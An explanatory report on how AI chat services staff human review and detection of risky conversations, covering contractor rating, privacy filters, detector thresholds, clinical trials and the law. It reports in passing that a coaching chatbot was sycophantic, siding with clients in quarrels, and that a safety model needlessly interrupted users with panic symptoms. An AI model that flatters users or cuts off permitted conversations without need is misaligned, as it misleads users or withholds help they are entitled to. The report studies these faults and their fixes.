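# Human review and continuous monitoring of AI chat logs: staffing, cost and reviewer fatigue

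## Who reads AI conversations, and why

In transcript review, a person reads a stored or live conversation between a user and an AI system to judge it. Companies that run chat services, from general assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT to apps for mental health support, employ people to do this. Some reviewers help improve the model's answers, while others look for users who are planning to hurt someone or who may be about to hurt themselves. On a large service, the model answers almost every message with no person watching, and software usually picks the tiny share of conversations that people read afterwards.

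Chat logs can contain things that a user has told nobody else. Hawaii Public Radio's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) is about Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025 at the age of 29. Her therapist had no idea that she was suicidal, and neither her parents nor her closest friend knew how bad things were. Months later the friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation in which Rottenberg had described her struggles to a ChatGPT "therapist" named Harry. Someone reviewing such logs could notice a danger that the people around a user have missed, but many people would presumably write less openly if they expected a stranger to look.

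### Four different jobs

"Human review" can mean any of four jobs, which differ in who reads the chats, when they read them, and what they can do afterwards. A user told only that "humans may review some chats" cannot tell whether anyone would notice a crisis.

| Job | Who reads | When | What the reader can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating answers | Contractors, often hired through outside firms | After the conversation, with no urgency | Score and criticise the answers, so that later versions of the model improve |
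| Investigating misuse | A small staff team trained on the company's rules | After software or a person has raised an alarm about an account | Close the case, ban the account, pass the case on |
| Clinical quality checks | Psychiatrists, psychologists and other clinicians | After the conversation, or on test conversations | Judge whether answers were safe, and change the guidance behind them |
| Stepping in | Crisis-trained staff or clinicians; sometimes a parent who receives an alert | While the user may still be in danger | Reach the user, or send someone who can |

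Stepping in requires live review, which means reading the conversation while it is going on or soon enough afterwards to affect what happens next. The other jobs mostly involve review after the fact, though a misuse investigator may still have to hurry if a user is planning something for the next day.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes how the company's systems route conversations to a small team when they detect a user who is planning to harm others. The team knows the usage policies and can ban accounts or, if it sees an imminent threat of serious physical harm, refer the case to the police. According to the same page, the model is trained to direct users who express suicidal intent to a crisis line, but the page mentions human review only for harm to others. A company can therefore have a working misuse team but no staff whose job is to intervene when a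 user is suicidal.

Clinicians who review AI conversations assess the model's answers more than the user. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists assessed more than 1,800 answers to difficult mental health conversations and found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesired answers from the new GPT-5 model than from the older GPT-4o. They agreed with one another 71 to 77 per cent of the time, which is only moderately better than the roughly 50 per cent expected if they had chosen between "desirable" and "undesirable" at random. Their reviews can change how the model answers in future, but they can't help the person who wrote the message.

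ChatGPT's alerts to parents are meant to let someone step in during a crisis, as is a message to a contact chosen by the user, which OpenAI was still exploring in August 2025. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that tests products for children, ran more than a dozen accounts on ChatGPT's teen version and found that alerts about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders often came late or never, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). OpenAI disputes the test, saying that linking a parent's account to a teenager's can take hours and that much of the testing may have ended before the alerts were active. Common Sense Media answers that some accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alert. The test covered too few accounts to establish a failure rate, but delays matter because a parent who is alerted late has no chance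 to interrupt the crisis.

### Project Lily: rating work in detail

The fullest public account of rating work comes from a leak. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, published by the technology news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) reported that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes with the entire conversation attached. OpenAI calls the programme Project Lily internally. Cox had seen internal documents and some of the prompts.

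IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily* retells how a contractor, whose title is "prompt reviewer", reads a conversation and summarises what the user was trying to get done. The reviewer then criticises several versions of the chatbot's reply and rates them from one to seven. OpenAI wants less sycophancy (the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them), fewer emojis and plainer, more restrained language. It also wants the model to stop presenting itself as a person. For example, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, ChatGPT may write that it found some information, but may not open a sentence with "as a chef, I like to".

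One contractor told 404 Media that the work pays more than $50 an hour, though the rate may differ for the hundreds of others. The same contractor called the job repetitive and complained that the guidelines change often and have at times contradicted each other. If so, scores from different months may not be comparable. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Contractors Hired To Humanise ChatGPT Were Caught Using AI* (2026), summarising a later 404 Media investigation, reports that contractors who reviewed OpenAI-related outputs lost their jobs or projects because they had used AI tools despite explicit bans. Ratings produced this way reflect, at least partly, another model's opinion.

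Lily's hundreds of reviewers rate the AI's replies, even when the user is in despair, and are not safety staff. According to Tom's Hardware, the project is separate from the manual review that looks for users who might hurt someone, and it does not grade factual accuracy beyond obvious mistakes.

The reviewers do not see usernames. Before a conversation reaches them, OpenAI runs it through Privacy Filter, a small language model that finds personal details and replaces each with a label. OpenAI has also released a public version, which looks for eight categories: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. In OpenAI's example, the filter removes the sender's name, phone number and email address from a work email, along with a file number and a product launch date, but keeps the text about the launch.

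On a standard benchmark, the public version of OpenAI's filter found 98 per cent of the personal details in the text. The chance of missing at least one grows with the number of details in a conversation. If a chat contains ten and the filter has an independent 2 per cent chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. This figure is only illustrative, because OpenAI uses a specially tuned version internally and real chats can be easier or harder to filter than benchmark text. OpenAI warns that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers, makes more mistakes when context is short, and is not an anonymisation tool.

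Some details identify a person without fitting any category, such as a user's mention that she is the only midwife on her island. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *OpenAI's New Privacy Filter* (2026) says that a sentence with no obvious identifier can still reveal someone when read with the surrounding text, and that OpenAI intends the filter to catch more of this than older tools did. Lily's reviewers, however, also receive a "user memories summary", a digest of what the person has used ChatGPT for before, which sometimes indicates where they may live. With that context, a reviewer can identify someone from an otherwise vague remark.

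### What the companies tell their users

OpenAI acknowledged to 404 Media that sensitive details can pass the filter. The site asked where OpenAI had told users that people may read their chats. The company did not answer, but after publication it pointed to a help-page notice that humans may review content to "improve model performance". Tom's Hardware found that this notice is at least two years old. OpenAI had therefore disclosed the practice, but where few users would see it, and one person who works with the prompts told 404 Media that users have no idea. The setting that makes chats available for model improvement is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans and off for business and education accounts. Switching it off does not withdraw earlier conversations.

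Anthropic, the maker of the Claude chatbot, confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that Anthropic limits this to users who have turned on a setting that allows it, and removes account identifiers first. Google states in the privacy notice for its Gemini assistant that humans review some saved chats. Tom's Hardware reads Perplexity's notice as neither confirming nor denying human review. Constantin also argues that European law made OpenAI responsible for informing users from the moment it collected their chats.

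Meta has a similar programme. Several of its contractors told reporters that the chats they reviewed showed phone numbers and email addresses, and two said they had seen selfies that users had sent to the chatbot (Shibu, 2025, *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users' Personal Data, Including Selfies*). A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company deliberately limits what contractors see, but permits them to see some personal information on projects about personalising the AI.

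### From a message to a record

Nearly any conversation can be useful to a rating project, but safety reviewers have to find particular ones, so their work begins with software. For example, a woman might talk to a general assistant for an hour about losing her job, then write late at night that she has put her papers in order and will not be a burden for much longer.

The model replies within seconds, and no person approves the reply first because a chat service could not keep users waiting for that. This is a human-on-the-loop design, in which the system acts by itself while people watch its overall performance and read selected cases. In a human-in-the-loop design, a person checks every output or case before it takes effect. A company can use both. OpenAI, for example, blocks some answers automatically but refers a case to the police only after a reviewer has judged it.

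Meanwhile an automated check scores her message or, better, the whole conversation. The check may be a classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories, or an LLM judge, a language model that scores or flags another model's conversations. The software flags a conversation that scores above a threshold chosen by the company, say 0.7. Her message contains no word for suicide and scores 0.6, so nothing further happens. If she is in danger, the detector has missed a real case, which is called a false negative. OpenAI has reported errors of this type in its blocking of harmful content. Its classifier sometimes underestimates how severe a text is, and the company was adjusting its thresholds in response.

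The software would have flagged her conversation at a threshold of 0.5. A flag sends a conversation to the queue for human review, and users and staff can set one too, for instance through a report button. The review is live if a reviewer opens the conversation while the woman is still typing, but if she logged off three hours ago, it is after-the-fact review and the reviewer has fewer ways to help.

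The reviewer now has to decide what the words mean. She may take "papers in order" for a remark about job applications and close the case, which would be a false negative by the reviewer, since the detector had flagged the conversation. She may also mark the model's reply as poor, try to reach the user, or escalate the case to someone with more expertise or authority. Whatever she does, she should record what she saw, what she decided, when and why, so that others can later work out whether the software or a person missed a case.

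A service can also lose track of a user whom its software and staff have both noticed. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a lawsuit cited in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). About a dozen employees discussed the case, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, and OpenAI banned the account without telling the police. She opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that Canadian police allege she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI says it learned of the second account only after the killings.

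### How many users are at risk

The best public figure for the size of the task is OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that around 0.15 per cent of active users in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025) applied this share to the 800 million weekly users of the time and got about 1.2 million people. In August 2026 Hawaii Public Radio applied the same share to 900 million users and got 1.35 million. OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer share, so nobody outside the company can say whether it has changed.

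Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.07 per cent of weekly users, which would be some 560,000 people out of 800 million. Adding the two groups together would count some users twice.

These shares are base rates, meaning the share of all cases that actually contain what one is looking for. The rate depends heavily on whether one counts users or messages. About 1 in 670 users shows explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. OpenAI estimates that 0.05 per cent of messages, or 1 in 2,000, contain such signs, even though that figure also includes implicit ones. A reviewer reading messages at random would therefore read about 2,000 for each one that contained any of these signs.

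OpenAI calls the numbers an initial analysis and warns that they may change materially, because the events are so rare that a small difference in method changes the result a lot. Its detection system also has to balance sensitivity (the share of real cases it catches, which OpenAI calls recall) against precision (the share of flagged conversations that are real cases). The company accepts some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. The weekly user figure covers only explicit signs, so it might not include someone who writes as obliquely as the woman with her papers in order.

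Even if the estimate is right, reviewers could not read everything. At an assumed, rather brisk five minutes each, reading one conversation from each of 1.2 million users would take 100,000 hours. That is 2,500 people reading forty hours a week without a break, assuming some earlier step has already picked those users out from the other 799 million.

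## Deciding how much to review and how quickly

OpenAI would need thousands of readers to cover even its riskiest conversations, but most services are far smaller than ChatGPT and can choose how much to review. A clinic whose chatbot serves a hundred patients can have someone read every conversation. How much reviewers read, and how soon, determines which harms they can prevent rather than only discover afterwards.

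### From every reply to a small sample

The most expensive option is to have a person approve each reply before the user sees it, but it is the only one that lets a person stop a harmful answer. If the model tells someone with an eating disorder how to hide skipped meals, the reviewer can delete the advice before the user reads it. The reviewer also sees what the user has written within minutes, without waiting for software to flag it. But if each approval takes two minutes, the user waits forty minutes over a conversation with twenty replies, and a reviewer has to be on duty whenever the user writes. In *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026) describe an AI coach that the US company Grow Therapy offers to patients between therapy sessions. They argue that approving every reply would defeat much of the purpose of such a tool.

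Reading every conversation soon afterwards costs less, because nobody has to wait for the next message and one reader can take in a whole conversation at once. Any bad answer has already reached the user by then, but a reader can still prevent harm that takes time to develop, for instance by phoning a user who has received wrong advice about stopping a medicine and has not yet acted on it, or by reaching a suicidal user in time. This option doesn't depend on a detector, so a reader would at least see a message as oblique as the one about "papers in order".

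If people read only flagged conversations, the cost depends on the number of flags, and a small team can open each one quickly. They can prevent as much harm in those conversations as someone who reads everything, but they prevent and discover nothing in the rest. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, a pilot study of a chatbot in group therapy for students, used this arrangement. The software flagged any mention of self-harm or abuse for immediate follow-up, and therapists would receive an alert if the chatbot produced harmful content. No such alert went off during the study, which could mean either that the chatbot produced no harmful content or that the detector missed some.

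Reviewing a random sample is the cheapest option, but the review comes too late for nearly everyone in the sample. A 1 per cent sample contains about one in a hundred crises, and a reviewer may not read that one until days later. Random samples are good for finding common faults. If 5 per cent of conversations contain a certain type of bad answer, a sample of 200 will include about ten examples. But if 1 in 2,000 conversations contains a crisis, the same sample has a 90 per cent chance of including none.

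Most large services therefore combine these options. Software checks every conversation within seconds, and people read the flagged ones soon afterwards. With less urgency, they also read a sample to find out what the software gets wrong.

### Three delays before help arrives

Three delays come between a user's message and any help: the time until software or a person detects the danger, until a reviewer reads the conversation, and until someone reaches the user.

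Suppose the woman with her papers in order writes her message at 11 p.m., and this time the threshold is low enough to flag it. The company scores the day's conversations in one batch at 2 a.m., so detection takes three hours. The review desk is closed overnight, so a reviewer doesn't read the case until 9 a.m., seven hours after the flag. She needs another forty minutes to find a phone number and reach the woman's sister. Help arrives after ten hours and forty minutes, even though the reviewer worked fast. Scoring each message as it arrives would save three hours, and a night shift could save most of the seven, but neither would help if the company had never asked for a contact.

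A service's published response time may cover only one of these delays. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, a pilot study, 8 per cent of participants triggered an automated safety alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours, and none of the cases met the criteria for contacting the participant. The two-hour figure covers only the time between an alert and its review, so it excludes participants who were in danger but triggered no alert. Because staff contacted nobody, the study also couldn't measure how long help would have taken.

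### Therabot: people who read everything

The best-known example of close supervision is the trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built at Dartmouth College. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, enrolled 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 the app and put 104 on a waiting list. For four weeks the app prompted participants to chat every day, and for the next four they could keep using it without prompts.

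Staff read the chatbot's replies after it had sent them. According to National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, trained staff supervised every reply and contacted participants to correct any that were inappropriate. MedPath's *First Clinical Trial Shows AI Therapy Bot Effective for Depression and Anxiety* reports that Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, personally monitored all the messages.

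According to Awesome Capital's *Mental Health AI Chatbot Rivals Human-Based Therapy in Less Time* (2025), a repost of a Medscape news report, staff had to step in 15 times over safety, for example after a participant had expressed suicidal thoughts, and 13 times because the chatbot had answered inappropriately, for instance with medical advice. Participants sent an average of 260 messages each, or about 27,600 in total, so staff intervened roughly once per thousand messages. These counts don't include any problems the staff missed.

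The 13 corrections affect the choice between options because a user who asks a calm question and gets bad medical advice shows no distress. A detector that flags only users in danger would miss that conversation. A service whose reviewers read only flagged conversations therefore needs software that also scores the model's answers.

Depression scores fell by 6.1 points in four weeks among Therabot's users, compared with 2.6 points among people on the waiting list. Staff monitored the chatbot during the trial, so the result can't show how much of the improvement came from the chatbot alone. Paul Appelbaum, a psychiatrist at Columbia University who took no part in the study, told Medscape that people may be tempted to conclude that patients can simply be left to chatbots, "but that is not what happened". Jacobson doubts that most commercial apps employ trained researchers to monitor what their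 chatbots write, according to MedPath.

Staff could read every message because the trial was small. Even if all the messages had been sent in the first four weeks, staff would have had fewer than a thousand a day to check.

### Grow Therapy: people who read a selection

Grow Therapy connects patients with more than 25,000 licensed clinicians in the United States. Over ten months, its patients held 352,649 conversations with the AI coach, or nearly 1,200 a day. Scult and colleagues describe three layers of protection, which they call preventive design, real-time monitoring and continuous evaluation.

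Preventive design happens before release. Psychologists write instructions that limit the coach to reflection and practising skills, and forbid it from diagnosing, recommending medication or handling a crisis itself. The company then tests the coach in simulated conversations. In one, a client asks for help with anxiety and only gradually reveals taking extra doses of a prescribed drug. An LLM judge scores the conversations, and staff check a sample of its scores against human ratings. Testers also try to get the coach to break its rules, and an outside firm audits its security.

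A second language model monitors the conversation in real time, assessing each message while the coach composes its answer. It considers the client's context instead of searching for particular words. If a message raises mild concern, the system sends a check-in question, such as whether a client who describes a conflict with a partner feels safe at home. If the client expresses active suicidal thoughts, the system pauses the conversation, displays the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline number and alerts the client's therapist through the company's online portal. The therapist then decides whether the client may use the coach again.

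The pause needs no human and can take effect within seconds, but Scult and colleagues don't report how soon the therapist sees the alert. A therapist who opens the portal the next morning can't do much about the night before, and until then the client has a phone number but can't use the coach. Therabot's designers instead let users in a high-risk chat keep talking to the bot, which would try to provide crisis intervention, according to the online publication CrisisTalk. That avoids cutting off someone in distress, but it leaves the conversation to the model when the risk is high. Grow Therapy's clients could also turn to a general chatbot during a pause. The company says clients appreciate a supervised tool, but it doesn't report how many switched.

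In continuous evaluation, an LLM judge scores every conversation for empathy, safety, clinical appropriateness and effectiveness, and licensed psychologists and social workers then read some of them. They review safety events first. Conversations that score low or run unusually long are more likely to be selected. The clinicians also read a random sample of conversations the judge did not flag.

These clinicians found that the safety model was unnecessarily sending users with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources and interrupting their conversations, so the company adjusted the thresholds. Scult and colleagues report that unnecessary interruptions fell and detection of genuine danger did not get worse, but they publish no numbers for either.

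The other fault was sycophancy. When clients complained about a friend or relative, the coach took their side and reinforced their view of the quarrel. Staff traced this partly to the coach's memory, because it adopted more of the client's version of events when it had more of the earlier conversation available. The company shortened the memory, and the coach then scored better on sycophancy. People can find problems like these two by reading a selection of conversations afterwards, because the faults recurred across conversations and no single conversation had to be caught in time.

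### Does reading everything make a service less safe?

Scult and colleagues argue that reviewing every conversation is expensive and may also reduce safety, because clinicians who read hundreds of mostly harmless conversations will stop noticing the rare serious one. They base this on vigilance research, in which people watching for rare events struggled to stay attentive for more than half an hour.

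This is a good argument against approving every reply on a large service. It is less convincing against reading every conversation afterwards, which the paper doesn't consider separately. Tired readers miss some cases, but they can still catch others in conversations that would otherwise go unread. Reading everything would lower the number of cases caught only if readers became so inattentive that they missed cases they would have recognised in a short queue of flagged conversations.

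That could happen. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a detector flags 80 of every 100 crises and that reviewers with a short queue recognise 90 per cent of the flagged ones. The service then catches 72. Reviewers who read everything would have to catch more than 72 per cent to do better, even though nearly everything they read would be harmless. Which approach catches more depends on how good the detector is and how badly attention suffers, and Scult and colleagues measured neither. A company could also have its staff read the flagged conversations first, while they are alert, and the others later.

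Reading every conversation would have been possible at Grow Therapy's size. At five minutes per conversation, 352,649 conversations take about 29,400 hours, which is roughly 17 people reading full time for ten months. The company could also ask therapists to review their own clients' conversations, which they can already open. Most chat services don't have this option. More than half of Grow Therapy's 25,000 clinicians have at least one client who uses the coach. If 12,500 therapists split the conversations evenly, each would read 28 in ten months, or fewer than three a month. The real distribution is surely uneven and the therapists would want to be paid, but this workload is far smaller than hundreds of transcripts for one clinician.

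The paper's main figure in favour of selective reading is that human reviewers confirmed low quality in flagged conversations at about four times the rate of unflagged ones. The share of bad conversations that the flags catch depends on how many conversations the judge flags. If it flags a share *f* of all conversations, and flagged ones are four times as likely to be bad, the flags catch 4*f* / (1 + 3*f*) of the bad ones. With 5 per cent flagged, that is 17 per cent, and the judge would have to flag 20 per cent to catch half. Scult and colleagues write that the flags capture "a substantial proportion of quality concerns", but they don't publish the share flagged. The figure also covers quality in general, so one can't derive a rate of missed crises from it.

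Reviewers were less likely to object to a low-scoring conversation if the safety model had already intervened. The paper interprets this as a sign that the intervention had put the conversation back on track. That may be right, but reviewers who knew about the intervention might have judged more leniently, and the paper doesn't report whether they knew.

The paper doesn't give the number of clinicians, the number of conversations they read or the rate of missed crises. Three of its five authors work for Grow Therapy, a fourth advises the company and the fifth collaborates with it on research. This doesn't make their account wrong, and it is useful for a company to describe its own faults in public, but the claim that selective reading is safer remains a plausible hypothesis. Therabot doesn't refute it, because nobody measured what its readers missed.

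### What the law requires

China came close to requiring live human intervention when users explicitly said they would kill or harm themselves. The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on human-like AI services in *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025). Under the draft, "human operators shall take over the conversation" and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact, in the English wording of Zhao and Sima's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), an article from the law firm King & Wood Mallesons. The draft also made these takeovers part of a provider's safety assessment.

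The final rules, in force since 15 July 2026, dropped the takeover requirement. Article 13, as given in the law firm City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), instead requires a provider that finds a user in extreme emotional distress to promptly generate calming content and encourage the user to seek help. If the user is clearly in a state that threatens life or health, such as attempting suicide, or is suffering a major financial loss, the provider must intervene with suitable assistance and promptly contact the guardian or emergency contact. The article does not specify that a person must do any of this, and it sets no time limit for "promptly".

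Other articles bear more directly on review. Article 9 requires staff and technical measures for managing content that match the type and size of the service and the characteristics of its users. Article 12 requires providers to collect the details of a guardian or emergency contact, which they need to fulfil the duty to call someone. Article 16 forbids them to give users' conversations to third parties unless the law provides otherwise or the person concerned has expressly agreed, so a provider that wants to hire an outside firm to read chats should check whether it needs consent.

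The rules cover services that simulate a personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants and education unless these involve such interaction. The rules are unlikely to apply to providers outside China, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). If a violation endangers life or health and harm results, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan, or about $15,000 to $30,000. The authorities can also order a provider to stop the service, which would presumably be a far heavier penalty.

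California requires less of chatbot operators. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), known as SB 243, requires operators to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm before their companion chatbots may engage with users. Operators must publish details of the protocol, which must include a notice referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Operators can do all this with software, and the law doesn't require anyone to read a conversation or contact a user's family. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

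From 1 July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis notices they issued and what protocols they have for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of the bill required operators to report how often suicidal thoughts came up and whether the user or the chatbot had raised them, and to undergo regular third-party audits. The enacted law doesn't require audits, and the only count it requires is of crisis notices. If that number doubles, the public won't know whether more users were in danger or the software had become more sensitive. The public also won't learn anything about the users the software missed.

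Illinois, Nevada and Utah restrict or ban AI chatbots in mental health care, and Scult and colleagues expect stricter rules in New York, which already has a law on AI companions. A company should check these laws before it plans a review desk, because reviewing conversations won't make a product legal in a state that bans it.

Article 13 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, requires a company to tell people when it collects their personal data what it will use the data for, on what legal basis, who will receive them and how long it will keep them. The company may name categories of recipients instead of individual firms. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that this kind of duty applies before any transfer of the data, whether or not the recipient can identify anyone. Constantin's argument about OpenAI's duty to its users rests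 on this ruling. On that reading, removing names before a contractor sees a chat protects the user, but the company must still tell the user beforehand. A service that plans to have people read conversations should therefore say at sign-up who will read them and why.

### Matching the effort to the service

None of these laws specifies how many conversations people must read or how quickly, and neither Therabot nor Grow Therapy compared different response times, so the table below is based on judgement. It assumes that software scores messages as they arrive. Its times run from the flag to when a reviewer opens the conversation, and don't include the time needed to reach the user. A company that can't meet these times at night should tell users that nobody is watching then, and display a crisis line automatically.

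| Type of service | What people read | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service or work assistant | User reports and a small random sample | Within days; within hours for a report of danger |
| General assistant with millions of users | Flagged conversations, plus a random sample | Within an hour, day and night, if a life may be at risk; within a week for the sample |
| Companion app | Flagged conversations, plus a larger sample that favours long ones | Within an hour, day and night, with an emergency contact on file |
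| Coach used between therapy sessions | Flagged, low-scoring and long conversations, plus a random sample | Within an hour by a clinician on call, without waiting for the user's own therapist; within a week for quality checks |
| New therapy chatbot in a trial | Every conversation, flagged ones first | Within minutes for flagged ones; the same day for the rest |
| Chatbot that proposes changes to treatment, such as a new dose | Every such proposal | Before the user sees it |

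## Choosing which conversations people read

Except at the smallest services, reviewers mostly read conversations that software has picked. They can't help a user whose conversation never reaches their queue. A company can easily count the false alarms in the queue, but it has to search outside it for the cases its software missed.

### Where flags come from

The simplest detector is a list of keywords. It flags any conversation that contains a phrase such as "kill myself", costs almost nothing to run and is easy to check. But it misses a user who writes "unalive" if that word isn't on the list, and it might flag "this deadline is killing me". The woman who had put her papers in order used no word that a sensible list would contain. Keyword searches are better at literal questions, such as whether the chatbot's reply included a crisis line's number.

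A classifier learns from labelled examples, so it can recognise wording that nobody thought to list. It may still miss a meaning that depends on something the user said earlier. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a user of Ash, a mental health chatbot made by the US company Slingshot AI, who used shapes and colours as a private code for self-harm and how close they were to it. When the user later wrote only in code, Ash's safety classifier didn't react, but the chatbot recognised the code and gave them crisis resources.

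An LLM judge can read a whole conversation and apply written instructions to it. Slingshot AI gives its judge several pages of instructions, which distinguish wanting to leave a situation from wanting to die and list feeling like a burden, combined with hints of departure, as a warning sign. This judge might well have flagged the woman with her papers in order. The instructions also treat a user's explicit promise not to act as a strong reason against flagging, unless there are signs of planning or escalation. If another company gave such promises less weight, its judge would find a different number of "real" cases in the same conversations.

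User reports can reveal faults that nobody has built a detector for, such as wrong advice about a medicine, but people who are planning suicide are unlikely to report their own conversations.

Companies can also use these methods in sequence. Ash's classifier first runs a fast model tuned to catch nearly anything relevant, then a slower language model to remove false alarms. If the second model confirms the risk, the app displays a banner with crisis resources.

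### What a good detector sends to the queue

Suppose a chat service handles 10,000 conversations a day, and 100 of them (1 per cent) involve a real risk of serious harm to someone. The service's detector has a sensitivity of 95 per cent, so it flags 95 of the 100 and misses 5. The detector's specificity, the share of harmless conversations it does not flag, is 99 per cent, so it also raises 99 false alarms among the 9,900 harmless conversations.

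Reviewers receive 194 flagged conversations a day, of which 95 are real cases, so the precision is 95 / 194, or 49 per cent. The other 99 are harmless. The detector flags only one harmless conversation in a hundred, but these false alarms make up about half of what reviewers read because harmless conversations outnumber real cases 99 to 1. Reviewers don't read the remaining 9,806 conversations, which include the 5 real cases the detector missed.

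In general,

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)).

The table shows what happens to the same service if real cases are rarer or the detector is less specific. Sensitivity stays at 95 per cent, and each flagged conversation takes ten minutes to read.

| Base rate | Specificity | Real cases flagged a day | False alarms a day | Precision | Hours of reading a day |
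|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 95 | 99 | 49% | 32 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 9.5 | 99.9 | 9% | 18 |
| 1% | 95% | 95 | 495 | 16% | 98 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 9.5 | 499.5 | 2% | 85 |

If real cases are ten times rarer, reviewers still have more than half as much to read, and about one in every eleven or twelve conversations they read is a real case. Lowering specificity from 99 to 95 per cent triples the reading.

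The specificity here applies to whole conversations. Developers often test detectors on single messages, which makes the detectors look more accurate than they will be in use. If a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless messages, and its errors are independent, a harmless conversation with twenty messages has an 18 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Real errors tend to cluster in the same conversations, so the true figure would probably be lower, but still well above 1 per cent.

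A detector can also do worse on messages from a new source. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested a crisis filter made by Verily, the health technology company where most of them work. On 1,800 simulated messages the team had created, the filter had a sensitivity of 99.0 per cent and a specificity of 99.2 per cent. On 794 messages from a dataset published by the chip company NVIDIA, sensitivity was 98.2 per cent but specificity fell to 85.9 per cent. At the second set of rates, the service with 10,000 conversations would get nearly 1,500 flags a day, or about 250 hours of reading.

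Half the messages in both of these test sets were crises. At a more realistic rate of 2 per cent, Nelson and colleagues project that 72 per cent of the messages flagged by Verily's filter would be real crises, based on its results on the simulated messages. With the specificity from the NVIDIA data, the figure would be about 12 per cent. They conclude that even the best filters will raise many false alarms, so people have to check the alerts.

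The same study found that OpenAI's general moderation filter caught 42 per cent of the crises in Verily's set, which included some kinds the filter doesn't cover. It caught 88 per cent of those in the NVIDIA data, which concerned suicide and self-harm. A company should measure a detector's accuracy on its own conversations rather than rely on someone else's test.

### Where to set the threshold

Suppose the invented service's detector has 95 per cent sensitivity and 99 per cent specificity at a threshold of 0.7. The table adds invented but plausible figures for a stricter and a looser threshold.

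| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flags a day | Cases missed a day | Hours of reading a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80% | 99.8% | 100 | 20 | 17 |
| 0.7 | 95% | 99% | 194 | 5 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 99% | 95% | 594 | 1 | 99 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 lets reviewers find 15 more cases with about 16 more hours of reading, or roughly an hour per case. Lowering it further to 0.5 adds only 4 more, and each takes about 17 hours of reading to find. The woman with her papers in order, whose message scored 0.6, would be one of those four.

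A chance to save a life justifies seventeen hours of review, but the company needs enough reviewers to do it. If it lowers the threshold without adding reviewers, the queue triples and the other 95 users wait longer. It could partly avoid this by having reviewers read the highest-scoring conversations first. It could also use two thresholds, so that a score of 0.5 displays a crisis line automatically and a score of 0.7 sends the conversation to a person. Automatic messages can do harm, though. In the instructions to its judge, Slingshot AI warns that users who are not suicidal find it distressing to be treated as if they were, and that this damages their trust.

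Changing the definition of a case can have much the same effect as moving the threshold. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model answers factual questions about a conversation, and fixed rules, settled by two trainee clinical psychologists, turn the answers into a decision. After the team revised the rules and questions, partly by narrowing the definition of acute distress, the specificity of the system's crisis signal rose from 28 to 61 per cent and its sensitivity fell from 94 to 83 per cent, measured against the clinicians' labels.

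A company also has to decide what to do with conversations that the software can't classify confidently. Sending all of them to human reviewers can easily create more work than the reviewers can do. Lyu and colleagues calculated that this policy would have sent 431 of 500 test conversations to human review. They had chosen borderline prompts for this test, so the share would be smaller on an ordinary service.

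### Reading what nobody flagged

Reviewers who read only flagged conversations can work out the detector's precision but not its sensitivity. In the example, they see 95 real cases and 99 false alarms a day. They would see the same queue if the detector were missing 50 cases a day instead of 5. To estimate how many it misses, someone has to read a random sample of the 9,806 conversations it didn't flag.

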